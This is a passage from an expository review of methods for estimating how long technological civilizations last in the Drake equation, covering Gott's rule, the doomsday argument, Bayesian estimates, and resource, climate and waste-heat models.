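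It also applies only to disasters that leave no observers. Alfano expects that some people would survive even a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. If their descendants could still write history, many would live in worlds whose records include a nuclear war. The absence of such a war from our record is therefore evidence that the hazard was not extremely high, though a few decades is too short a period to distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from 1%.

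Using Earth to estimate the hazard elsewhere introduces the bias less directly. We may have survived because our institutions are unusually safe, and most other civilizations may have failed sooner. Other civilizations may instead be safer than ours, since a planet that never divided into nuclear-armed rivals would have avoided Alfano's hazard altogether. We cannot determine which is more typical from one surviving planet.

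### Why a filter must catch nearly every civilization

A danger can be likely to destroy us and still fail to explain a silent Galaxy. Take Garrett's production rate of 0.01 civilizations a year, and suppose that a fraction s of them escape every early danger and then stay detectable for a billion years. The number of these long-lived civilizations in the Galaxy is

$$N_{long} = 0.01 \times s \times 10^9 = 10^7 s$$

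If the danger destroys 99% of civilizations, 100,000 long-lived ones remain. For their expected number to fall below 1, fewer than one in 10 million can survive.

This is difficult for any explanation that depends on politics. Alfano's hazard, at its moderate level, would take about 4,300 years to eliminate all but one in 10 million civilizations, and only if hardly any of them disarmed, united or made their warning systems reliable in that time. Garrett thinks that all technical civilizations will probably misjudge AI badly, but he reasons from the pace of change and the rivalries on one planet. His reasons make a good case that many civilizations would fail, but it is much harder to believe that practically none would succeed.

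*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that civilizations face the ordinary odds of surviving in a dangerous universe rather than a single overwhelming danger. Seven independent dangers that each destroyed 90% of civilizations would together leave only one in 10 million. But the dangers are unlikely to be independent, because a society that manages nuclear weapons well may also be better at managing biotechnology and AI. This correlation would raise the share of survivors above one in 10 million.

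Self-destruction also need not fully explain why we see no other civilizations. Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents lifeless planets from producing visible, expanding civilizations, and most of the steps he proposed come before technology. Wilman and colleagues illustrate his idea with eleven steps, each with about a 1% chance of success. Together they give a probability of $10^{-22}$ per star, so we would probably be alone among the roughly $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe. Avoiding self-destruction is only one of the eleven steps, so even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the early steps would still account for nearly all of the silence. Rahvar and Rouhani likewise derive their upper limit of about 5,000 years for L by assuming that every habitable planet eventually produces technology, and they allow longer lifetimes if fewer planets do.

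## Estimating a lifetime from the time already elapsed

Risk models need a probability for every danger, and most of those probabilities are guesses. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a method that needs only the age of the thing being studied. He argued that if we observe something at a random moment of its existence, we can be 95% confident that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

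### Gott's rule

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of how he thought of the method. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. Nothing about the Wall's history had determined the date of his trip, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end a third as long. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

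The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Let $t_p$ be the time already elapsed, $t_f$ the time still to come and T the total. At a random moment, $t_p/T$ is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever $t_p/T$ is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

This probability is 2.5% for Y = 39 and 97.5% for Y = 1/39, so there is a 95% probability that a thing's remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For Y = 1 it is 50%, so the median forecast is that the remaining lifetime will equal the current age.

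Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the rule predicts that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, points out that the implied total lifespan is similar to those of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, Neanderthals 300,000, and mammal species average 2 million. For a civilization that has used radio for 100 years, the rule predicts between 2.6 and 3,900 more years.

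Gott also applied his reasoning to the Drake equation. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* cites his paper for an L of 12,100 years and a production rate of at most about 0.01 civilizations a year. The L is for the average radio civilization, so it need not fall within the range for ours. The rate assumes that a habitable planet typically takes several billion years to produce technology, as Earth did. Multiplying L by the rate gives at most about 121 radio-transmitting civilizations in the Galaxy.

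Gott was more pessimistic about large civilizations. He thought we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy, because if civilizations usually spread across their galaxies, most observers would live in one that had, and we would be unusual. In a passage quoted by Science Frontiers, he also expected that no civilization in the Galaxy had built a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of collectors that captures most of a star's light.

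### An average that depends on the ceiling

The Drake equation needs a mean lifetime, and Gott's rule does not have one. The rule is equivalent to a probability density of $t_p/T^2$ for the total lifetime T. If no civilization can last longer than $T_{max}$, the mean is approximately

$$\int_{t_p}^{T_{max}} T \cdot \frac{t_p}{T^2}\,dT = t_p \ln\left(\frac{T_{max}}{t_p}\right)$$

which grows without limit as $T_{max}$ does. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* makes a related point about the equation itself: L could in principle be arbitrarily large, so without an upper limit on a civilization's age it could offset small values of the other factors.

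If 100 years have elapsed and the maximum lifetime is 10 billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy, the mean total lifetime is 100 × ln(100,000,000), or about 1,800 years. The median is only 200 years. Half of that mean comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting more than a million years.

The exact ceiling matters little, because the mean grows only with its logarithm. Lowering the ceiling from 10 billion years to a million halves the mean. The rate at which the probability of long lifetimes falls off matters far more. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, studied lifetimes whose probability density falls as $T^{-\alpha}$. Gott's rule corresponds to α = 2. The table applies three values of α to a civilization that has already lasted 100 years, with the same ceiling of 10 billion years.

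| α | Median total lifetime, years | Mean total lifetime, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 (Gott's rule) | 200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 141 | 200 |

The medians differ by less than a factor of three, but the means differ by a factor of 5,000. A single elapsed century provides almost no evidence about which α is right.

Balbi and Grimaldi expect α to be above 1, because a transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs. Lindy's law, the observation that old technologies tend to outlast new ones, can narrow the range a little. α must be above 2 if the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age, but only above 1 if just the median is. Although we are usually more likely to detect long-lived civilizations, with α = 3 and a minimum duration of one year, 95% of detectable signals would last less than 20 years.

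Using 1,800 years as L has two further problems. First, as with Drake's poll, the distribution describes our uncertainty about one civilization, not differences between planets. Second, 1,800 years is a mean for civilizations that have already lasted 100 years, whereas L includes those that fail sooner. If lifetimes followed Gott's distribution, starting from a minimum of one year, only 1% of civilizations would reach 100 years, and L would be about 23 years.

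### Caves's objection

Caves tried the rule on cases where we already know roughly what to expect. It gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that 20 have passed. The rule gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, although only 10 remain. A third example is an excited atom that decays at a known, constant rate, so its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The same would be true of a civilization with a known, constant hazard.

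Gott agrees that one should use better information where it exists. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule predicted he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Term limits and the record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he served 2,795. Gott argues that nobody has such records for other intelligent species, so the rule may be the best we can do.

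Caves has a deeper objection, which applies even when we know nothing except the age. Suppose radio civilizations last either 200 or 20,000 years, both seem equally likely beforehand, and we find that ours is 100 years old. On Gott's reasoning, this favours the shorter lifetime by 100 to 1, because the hundredth year is one of 200 in a short lifetime but one of 20,000 in a long one. However, a random moment will usually fall outside a civilization's lifetime, and it is 100 times as likely to fall within the longer one. The two effects cancel, so learning the age rules out lifetimes shorter than 100 years and leaves the relative odds of all the others unchanged.

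Caves concludes that the rule is correct when we do not know a thing's age, but then it cannot forecast anything. Getting Gott's forecasts from a known age requires assuming beforehand that the probability density of the lifetime $T$ falls as $1/T^2$. This is the same as assuming a hazard rate of one divided by the age, or 1% a year at 100 years and 0.1% at 1,000. It is Eubanks's borderline case, in which the hazard falls just too slowly for anyone to survive forever. In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. He thinks human institutions have one, since their loyalties and management change over a generation of about 30 years.

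Gott replied that he assumes only that he doesn't know the time scale, not that there isn't one. He cites an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems sensible to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. I find this convincing up to a point, but Caves's method can give the same answer. If the geysers have different, unknown rates of stopping, a long eruption is evidence of a low rate. The example supports the idea that old things tend to last longer, but not the particular numbers 1/39 and 39.

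### What the successful forecasts test

Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway the day his paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted range. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. Its predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

We would expect these results from Caves's analysis. If we pick a random date and look at everything in progress, some things will be near their beginnings and others near their ends, so about 95% will fall within the range whatever their typical lifetimes are. The rule can therefore work well for a whole group but badly for a member whose age we know.

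Caves proposed testing the rule on 24 dogs owned by members of his department, and Gott expects it to succeed for at least 22 of them. For a 14-year-old dog, however, the rule gives an even chance of reaching 28, when the record lifespan Gott cites is 29.4 years. Gott answers that one should not apply the rule only to the youngest or oldest dogs, because they are special. But although we know how long our civilization has used radio, we don't know whether 100 years makes it young or old.

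### Which clock to use

The forecast also depends on what one counts and from when.

| What one counts | Amount so far | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of radio | 100 | 100 more years | 2.6 to 3,900 |
| Years of cities | about 6,000 | 6,000 more years | 150 to 230,000 |
| Years of our species | 200,000 | 200,000 more years | 5,100 to 7.8 million |
| Human births | about 100 billion | 770 more years | 20 to 30,000 |

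The last two rows both forecast the end of humanity, but their medians differ by a factor of 260. The first of them assumes that we are observing at a random year in humanity's existence. The last row assumes that we were born at a random place in the order of all human births, and that births continue at about 130 million a year. The two assumptions about our position differ because the population has grown so much.

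The rows for radio and for our species are compatible only if radio very probably ends first. The species has a 97.5% chance of lasting another 5,100 years, while radio has about a 2% chance of lasting that long. Gott draws a similar conclusion about human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993 and which he estimated had between 10 months and 1,248 years left. He worries that it will end before we settle other planets, and recommends founding a colony on Mars within 45 years. By the same reasoning, we should expect to lose anaesthetics and vaccines long before we go extinct, simply because they are recent.

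It is also doubtful that we are at a random moment. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Estimates of L may have a similar problem. People wrote down the Drake equation within decades of building the first radio telescopes, and other civilizations may also start asking how long they will last as soon as they can look for one another. If civilizations mostly ask this question early, being early ourselves tells us little about L. Gott's reasoning works better if they keep asking for as long as they last, because most people who ask in a long-lived civilization would then live long after its start.

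### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter proposed the closely related doomsday argument in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The argument uses a person's place in the order of human births. Gott adapts an example from Leslie in which one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. That draw is 100 times as likely from the urn with 10 balls, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the ball came from that urn.

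Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. A birth rank of about 100 billion is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. Someone who thought beforehand that the smaller total had only a 1% chance would have to raise this to 91%. The argument makes an existing forecast, such as one from a study of nuclear risks, more pessimistic, whereas Gott's rule produces a forecast without needing a prior one.

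A common reply is that our existence is also evidence. If 1,000 times as many people ever live, any particular person is 1,000 times as likely to be among them, so existing favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. This exactly cancels the shift from the birth rank, just as Caves's correction cancels Gott's shift. The philosopher Dennis Dieks made this objection in 1992, and its premise is now called the self-indication assumption.

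The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects this premise, which has a strange consequence. If one theory of the universe implied a trillion times as many observers as another, the premise would make us almost certain that the first theory was true before anyone did an experiment. Applied to civilizations, the premise favours a high production rate, because more civilizations means more observers. It does not by itself favour a long L once we know our age, since every civilization that lasts a century passes through its hundredth year only once.

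Gott agrees with the reply that we probably belong to a longer-lived species than most, just as people are more likely to come from large towns than small ones. But he argues that if people have no idea how large towns are in general, they learn nothing about it from having a home town. His argument works only if our existence is not evidence about how long civilizations last in general, which is the point in dispute.

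### Bayesian estimates from one civilization

Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible value before seeing the evidence, and then give more weight to the values that make the evidence more likely. Because we can observe only one civilization, the result depends heavily on the prior and on what counts as the evidence.

Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice of the University of Nottingham avoided forecasting L. Their paper, *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020), repeats a complaint that Gott had "spun phantom knowledge from complete ignorance". But they too extrapolate from Earth. Astronomy's *How many extraterrestrial civilizations could be trying to communicate with us* explains that they expect intelligent life to evolve wherever conditions are like ours, in about the time it took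 here. Taking our 100 years of radio as the lower limit for L, they get about 36 civilizations in the Galaxy, with a range from 4 to 211. That limit applies only to us, and the average could be shorter if most civilizations fail sooner.

Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, applies Bayes's theorem to the factors between star formation and L. Like Glade and colleagues, he treats them as conditional probabilities, and he assumes that each lies between 0.1 and 1. He therefore assumes that life has at least a 10% chance of arising on a habitable planet.

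He does not infer L from our own case either, but replaces it with the time a civilization has to spend searching. He calculates this time from the energy it commits, the resolution of its telescopes and the waste heat its planet can tolerate. He finds that a civilization committing the output of one nuclear power plant must search for at least 22 years to expect a result, and might need a few thousand years to cover a hundred stars.

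The 22-year figure depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Bertolami replaces the rate of star formation with the fraction of stars that resemble the Sun, which is a pure number, so multiplying by a time no longer gives a number of civilizations. His formula gives 22 years only if time is in seconds, and would give about 700 million years if time were in years.

A simpler calculation shows what we can infer about L from our own century. Suppose, as Kipping and colleagues did, that all civilizations have the same constant hazard. Suppose also that every order of magnitude for L up to 10 billion years is equally likely beforehand. The probability of the evidence then depends on how we describe it. If the evidence is only that we have survived for 100 years, its probability is $e^{-100/L}$. If it is that a civilization observed at a random moment in its existence was 100 years old, that probability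 is multiplied by 1/L.

| What counts as the evidence | Median estimate of L, years | Mean estimate of L, years |
|---|---|---|
| We have survived for 100 years | 1.3 million | 560 million |
| A random moment found us at age 100 | 144 | 1,800 |

The random-moment version reproduces Gott's rule. The survival version rules out very short values of L but otherwise leaves the prior almost unchanged, so its results depend mostly on the prior's upper limit of 10 billion years. If that limit were a million years instead, the median would fall from 1.3 million years to about 13,000.

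## Models of energy use, resources and long-term futures

Gott's rule forecasts a civilization's lifetime without specifying what ends it. Other researchers start from a cause that any technological society might share, its need for energy and materials whose use changes its planet. Frank and Sullivan (2014), in *Sustainability and the astrobiological perspective*, used the Drake equation to link this problem on Earth with the lifetimes of civilizations elsewhere. They proposed studying it with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change one another over time.

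### A population and its planet

Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, built a set of such models. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity dominates Earth's environment, and they asked whether other civilizations would go through something similar. In outline, the equations take this form:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = n\,[\,b - d(e)\,] \qquad\qquad \frac{de}{dt} = i\,n - r(e)$$

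Here n is the population, and e is how far the environment has moved from its original state, for example by warming. The birth rate b rises with the energy the society harvests, and the death rate d(e) rises as the environment gets worse. Each person's resource use has an impact i, and r(e) is the planet's capacity to recover. The population can hold steady only where births match deaths and total impact matches recovery, which gives n = r(e)/i. Other things being equal, a resource with a tenth of the impact supports ten times as many people.

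The simplest version has one resource. The next adds a cleaner resource that the society can switch to, and the last adds runaway feedback, in which a disturbed planet keeps changing on its own.

The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes the outcomes. In a die-off, the population overshoots what the planet can support and then falls to a steady level far below its peak. In a stable outcome, the society notices the damage and switches to the cleaner resource in time, and population and temperature level off. In a collapse, the population falls steeply and civilization ends. Some of these societies never switch, and others switch too late.

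A late switch can fail because the planet responds slowly or starts to warm by itself. Suppose a society warms its planet by 0.02 degrees a year, runaway warming begins at 3 degrees, and changing fuels takes 50 years. The society adds another 0.5 degrees during the change, so it has to begin by year 125. A change begun in year 130 would be too late, even though the planet would still be 0.4 degrees below the threshold at that point.

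Estimating L from these outcomes also requires knowing how many people a detectable society needs, because a die-off might end a civilization's detectable period or barely interrupt it. Frank illustrates a die-off as seven out of ten people you know dying quickly, and he doubts that a complex technological civilization could survive it. However, three tenths of today's population is about 2.4 billion people, roughly the number alive in 1950, when radio was common.

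*How do we know there is such a thing*, an essay about the models, reports that Frank said stability, die-off and collapse are roughly equally likely in them. These proportions depend on the range of values the researchers tried, so they do not mean that a third of real civilizations collapse. Frank told Scientific American that the models do not predict the history of any particular planet.

### A version fitted to Earth

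Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the abstract environment with a climate model and assumed that the civilization burns fuel. If x is the concentration of carbon dioxide and T the temperature, their equations are

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \min\left[\,gn\left(1+\frac{x-x_0}{\Delta x}\right),\; g\,(n_{max}-n)\right] - gn\left(\frac{T-T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = kn$$

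The growth rate before industry is g, and every additional Δx of carbon dioxide, which they set at 30 parts per million, stands for enough new technology to raise growth by another g. Growth slows as the population nears the most the planet can feed, $n_{max}$. Warming raises the death rate, and ΔT is the civilization's tolerance, 5 degrees for Earth. Near the food limit, growth and deaths balance when

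$$n = \frac{n_{max}}{1+\left(\frac{T-T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2}$$

so 5 degrees of warming halves the population that the planet can support, and 10 degrees cuts it to a fifth.

Savitch and colleagues started the model in 1820 and adjusted the death rate and emissions per person until it reproduced Earth's population and temperature since then. Most such models are compared with less data, but this is still a weak test. Both curves rise smoothly, and matching them does not test the decline, which is the part of the model that matters for L. In the model, growth slows only because of food or heat, whereas human population growth is already slowing as people choose to have fewer children.

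Adding carbon dioxide warms a planet much less if its atmosphere already contains a lot of it. In the approximation Savitch and colleagues use, adding 284 parts per million to Earth's pre-industrial 284 warms the planet by about 2.8 degrees. Adding the same amount to an atmosphere with ten times as much carbon dioxide would cause only about 0.4 degrees of warming. But most animals cannot tolerate very high carbon dioxide, so civilizations may arise mainly on planets whose climates are easy to disturb.

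This version cannot produce a stable outcome. Nothing removes carbon dioxide and the civilization never changes fuel, so the planet keeps warming for as long as anyone lives there. Savitch and colleagues say they deliberately left out the civilization's response. Their results therefore address how often civilizations run into climate trouble, but not how often it destroys them.

### The limit set by waste heat

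A society that solved its carbon problem would still heat its planet, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, which is an average of about 20 terawatts. Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. If power use grows by 1% a year, the time it takes to reach 1% of that sunlight, about 59 times present use, is

$$t = \frac{\ln 59}{\ln 1.01} \approx 410 \text{ years}$$

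To match all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, energy use must grow to 5,900 times its present level, which takes about 870 years. The second hundredfold increase takes only about 460 more years, because each hundredfold increase takes the same time under exponential growth.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this heat would do. A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if waste heat is a fraction q of the absorbed sunlight, a planet that starts at Earth's 288 kelvin warms by

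$$288 \times \left[(1+q)^{1/4} - 1\right] \text{ degrees}$$

The table combines this formula with present power use.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming, degrees | Years at 2% growth | Years at 1% growth | Years at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 210 | 410 | 4,100 |
| 9% | 6 | 310 | 630 | 6,200 |
| 72% | 42 | 420 | 840 | 8,400 |
| 100% | 54 | 440 | 870 | 8,700 |

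Balbi and Lingam chose 6 degrees because one study found that rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees, a planet like Earth begins to lose its water to space. They conclude that a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years if its energy use grows exponentially at about 1% a year. The industrial average has been nearer 2%.

They also calculate the highest level that a planet-bound society can reach on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of power use on which humanity stands at about 0.73. Their answer of 0.85 to 0.9 looks like an error. A level of 0.9 is 1,000 terawatts, which by their own formula would warm Earth by only about 0.6 degrees. Reaching the 42-degree threshold takes about 88,000 terawatts, or a level of 1.09. Forgetting to convert the width of the habitable zone from multiples of Earth's sunlight into watts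 would produce the published figure. The same mistake would explain why they put the maximum lifetime at 1% growth under 1,000 years for every kind of star, when their formula gives about 1,350 for a star like the Sun. Their main conclusion still holds, because a thousandfold error in the allowed heat shifts the date by only about 700 years.

For the same reason, better engineering does not help for long. At 1% growth, cutting waste heat to a tenth would gain 230 years. Solar panels heat the planet only by absorbing light that the planet would otherwise have reflected. On Earth, that is at most 30% of the incoming light, so switching entirely to solar panels would gain about 120 years.

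However, the calculation applies only to continued growth, and a society can stop growing. One that levelled off at 1% of absorbed sunlight would use 59 times as much power as we do, warm its planet by less than a degree, and face no further danger from waste heat. A society could also move its industry into space or shade the planet. Waste heat therefore shortens L only for civilizations that keep growing through centuries of obvious warming. At 1% annual growth, warming would take more than 200 years to rise from 0.7 to 6 degrees.

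### Whether fast growth can last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, apply the same idea to the whole Galaxy. They object that people who expect a Galaxy full of settlers are usually extrapolating from a few centuries of human expansion, which may not be sustainable. If it is not, civilizations that try it would collapse or slow down. The absence of visitors would then rule out only fast-growing civilizations that last, and slow-growing ones and the survivors of a collapse could still exist.

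The arithmetic supports them on exponential growth. If settlers spread outward at a tenth of the speed of light while their total power use grew by 1% a year, after 4,500 years they would have reached about a million stars but would need more power from each than the Sun produces. Exponential growth in power use eventually exceeds the supply because the volume the settlers can reach grows only as the cube of time.

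A civilization could stop growing exponentially and still spread, though, by keeping each settlement the same size and occasionally founding a new one. At a thousandth of the speed of light, it would cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, or 1% of the Galaxy's age. Any explanation of why nobody is here therefore requires that expansion stop or the settlements die out. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a civilization could in principle fill the Galaxy quickly and then settle into slower growth. They infer that none has done so from the fact that we see no galactic civilization, but that is the observation they set out to explain.

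### Burnout or a turn to stability

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a reason why growth might end badly. They start from research on cities, which found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use grow faster than population. Doubling a city multiplies such quantities by about 2.3, which corresponds to an exponent β of about 1.2. The growth equation for a city of n people is

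$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}\,n^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}\,n$$

where $Y_0$ sets the resources available, R is what it takes to maintain one person, and E is what it takes to add one. With β above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the population does, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Ignoring maintenance, a population that now grows by 1% a year gets there in 1/(0.2 × 0.01) = 500 years.

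Since no real population can do this, the society must either collapse or find an innovation that restarts the process. Each restart begins with more people, so the next deadline comes sooner. If every cycle starts with ten times the population of the last, the first deadline comes after 500 years, the second after another 315 and the third after another 199, and all of them fall within about 1,350 years. Wong and Bartlett think the cycles could continue forever with β below 2, but this requires the proportional growth in each cycle to shrink. Burnout comes when a society needs innovations faster than it can produce them. Wong and Bartlett suspect that the internet is turning the whole world into one city that follows the same equation.

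They call the alternative homeostatic awakening, in which a society understands its course early enough to change it and gives up unlimited growth for stability. They cite smaller precedents, including the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) reply in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that a pattern among cities need not hold for a civilization. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than population, with an exponent of about 0.87. They regard Wong and Bartlett's historical examples, such as Angkor and Babylon, as local collapses after which neighbours and successors reorganized what remained. They also point out that governments can learn from places where a crisis arrived first, as many did during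 the COVID-19 pandemic.

Cities also grow partly by attracting people from elsewhere, which a planet cannot do. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet for their hypothesis and that cities may be peculiar to Earth. The hypothesis describes a possible mechanism for short lifetimes, but nobody has shown that the mechanism operates on a global scale.

Wong and Bartlett say that the proportion of civilizations that awaken does not matter for the Fermi question, because neither those that awaken nor those that burn out go on to fill the Galaxy. But the proportion strongly affects L. They expect the distribution of lifetimes to have two peaks, one for civilizations that burn out and a much later one for those that stabilize, and even a small group of stable civilizations could dominate the average.

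Whether stability lengthens L depends on whether stable civilizations remain detectable. Suppose that 90% of civilizations burn out after 200 detectable years, and 10% stabilize and survive for a million years. If the stable ones remain detectable throughout, L is about 100,000 years. If they become too quiet to detect after 300 years, L is 210 years, although the mean survival time is still about 100,000 years.

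Wong and Bartlett think that societies close to burnout may be the easiest to detect because they alter their planets most drastically. Balbi and Lingam note that stable societies may use little energy and so be harder to find. If a stable society emits 1% as much detectable power as one near burnout, the same telescope can find it only a tenth as far away. In a flat galaxy, stable societies would have to last 100 times as long for us to detect as many of them. They could do so by lasting 20,000 years instead of 200, for example.

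### A ceiling on technology

In *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025), the astronomer Robin Corbet suggests that technology levels off. Corbet assumes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, somewhat ahead of ours but without any further advance as transformative as harnessing electricity. They would not build giant structures around stars or run powerful beacons for millions of years. Some would send out probes, but after meeting perhaps a hundred societies much like their own, they would decide that more exploration was not worth the cost and risk.

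Corbet cites three signs that progress may be slowing: slower improvement in computer chips, a fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979, and a study that found papers and patents becoming less disruptive. A slowdown of a few decades in some fields is poor evidence for a permanent ceiling. Corbet answers that even if the slowdown is temporary, physics must eventually impose a limit. That is probably true, but the limit could be far above the level the argument needs.

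A ceiling on technology does not by itself make civilizations short-lived. Corbet's illustrative figure of 100,000 civilizations implies a lifetime L of a million years if civilizations arise at a rate of 0.1 a year. The boredom also takes time to develop, since with that many civilizations and probes that advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, meeting a hundred societies takes about 1.85 million years.

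The ceiling limits how far away we could notice anyone. Corbet expects the next radio telescopes, or those a generation or two later, to have a reasonable chance of picking up leaked signals, although Earth's own leakage is fading. He says the weakest part of his argument is that it requires practically every civilization to lose interest in exploring or never begin.

### A thousand years of simulated futures

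*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, April 2026) models ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years. Its main result is the duty cycle, the fraction of that time for which a civilization is active. Vartan (2026) reported on the model in September in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*.

Each simulated society begins with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a disaster strikes, and the chance of a disaster is the same each year. It then stays dormant for some decades and restarts with part of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the inputs. The table shows seven of the ten scenarios.

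| Scenario | Kind of society | Years until the first stock runs out | Chance of disaster per year | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | egalitarian, with abundant resources | never | 0 | 100% |
| Out of Eden | in harmony with nature and machines | never | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | post-biological | 25,000 | 0.05% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | expanding aggressively | 690 | 0 | 91% |
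| Ouroboros | growing and collapsing repeatedly | 620 | 0 | 87% |
| Restoration | rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 270 | 0.1% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | low-impact, limited by its environment | 240 | 0 | 38% |

The other three are an authoritarian state short of resources, a deregulated and fragmented society, and a high-technology society exposed to cascading failures. These three and the last four in the table collapsed in every run.

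The Golden Age and Out of Eden scenarios never collapsed because Blanco and colleagues gave them no resource depletion and no disasters. Most of the collapses were also certain or nearly certain from the start. In six scenarios, resources run out within 1,000 years even without a disaster. In a seventh, the high-technology society, a 0.5% chance of disaster each year leaves less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

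One can even work out some of the duty cycles by hand. Living with the Land starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24. In 1,000 years it completes six of these shorter active periods:

$$240 + 6 \times 24 = 384 \text{ active years}$$

This is the 38% that the simulation found. The figure also depends on the simulation stopping after 1,000 years. If the cycle continued, the society would be active for 24 years in every 124, and its duty cycle would fall towards 19%.

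Some of the inputs are hard to defend. The Living with the Land scenario is meant to have a low impact, yet it depletes resources faster than any other. Stocks never regrow while a society is active, so a society that depletes its stock at all cannot last indefinitely, however much sunlight or forest it has. Technology grows in the model but has no effect on resources, disasters or recovery. Blanco and colleagues state that the values describing collapse and recovery are assumptions chosen to fit each scenario's story and are not based on observation.

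They then varied the inputs one at a time and found that the rate of resource use and the share of the stock recovered after a collapse usually mattered most, except in the high-technology scenario, where disasters did. They conclude that consuming less may be at least as important as preventing disasters, and that seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge could help survivors rebuild. This advice is reasonable, but the ranking of the inputs depends partly on the ranges they tried, since they varied resource use by a factor of 25 and never raised the risk of disaster above 0.5% a year.

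Blanco and colleagues calculate an effective L for the Drake equation by multiplying the duty cycle by the length of the simulation. Since the simulation lasts 1,000 years, this L cannot exceed 1,000 years, whatever happens to civilizations afterwards. The duty cycle is more useful as a correction to a lifetime estimated another way, and the correction is small. A duty cycle of 38% reduces N by a factor of 2.6, while estimates of L differ by factors of millions.

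Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent civilizations could explain why we have detected nobody, but a factor of 2.6 explains very little. Civilizations may also remain detectable during the gaps. In Living with the Land, each gap lasts about 100 years, so any sign of technology that took a century to fade would last through it.

### Policy as a number

Most of these models represent deliberate choices as a fixed number, if they include them at all. Taylor's *Environmental crises* shows how much such a number can matter, using a model of Easter Island, whose history Frank and colleagues also drew on. In the model, the island either settles into a steady state or passes a tipping point, after which both the people and their resource die out. More effective governance limits overharvesting and moves the steady state further from catastrophe. But the strength of governance is an input,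 so the model cannot predict whether an actual society would govern itself well.

Easter Island is also an uncertain example. *Alien apocalypse* gives the conventional history, in which a population of about 10,000 used up its resources and fell to about 2,000 by the 18th century, but some archaeologists doubt that such a crash happened.

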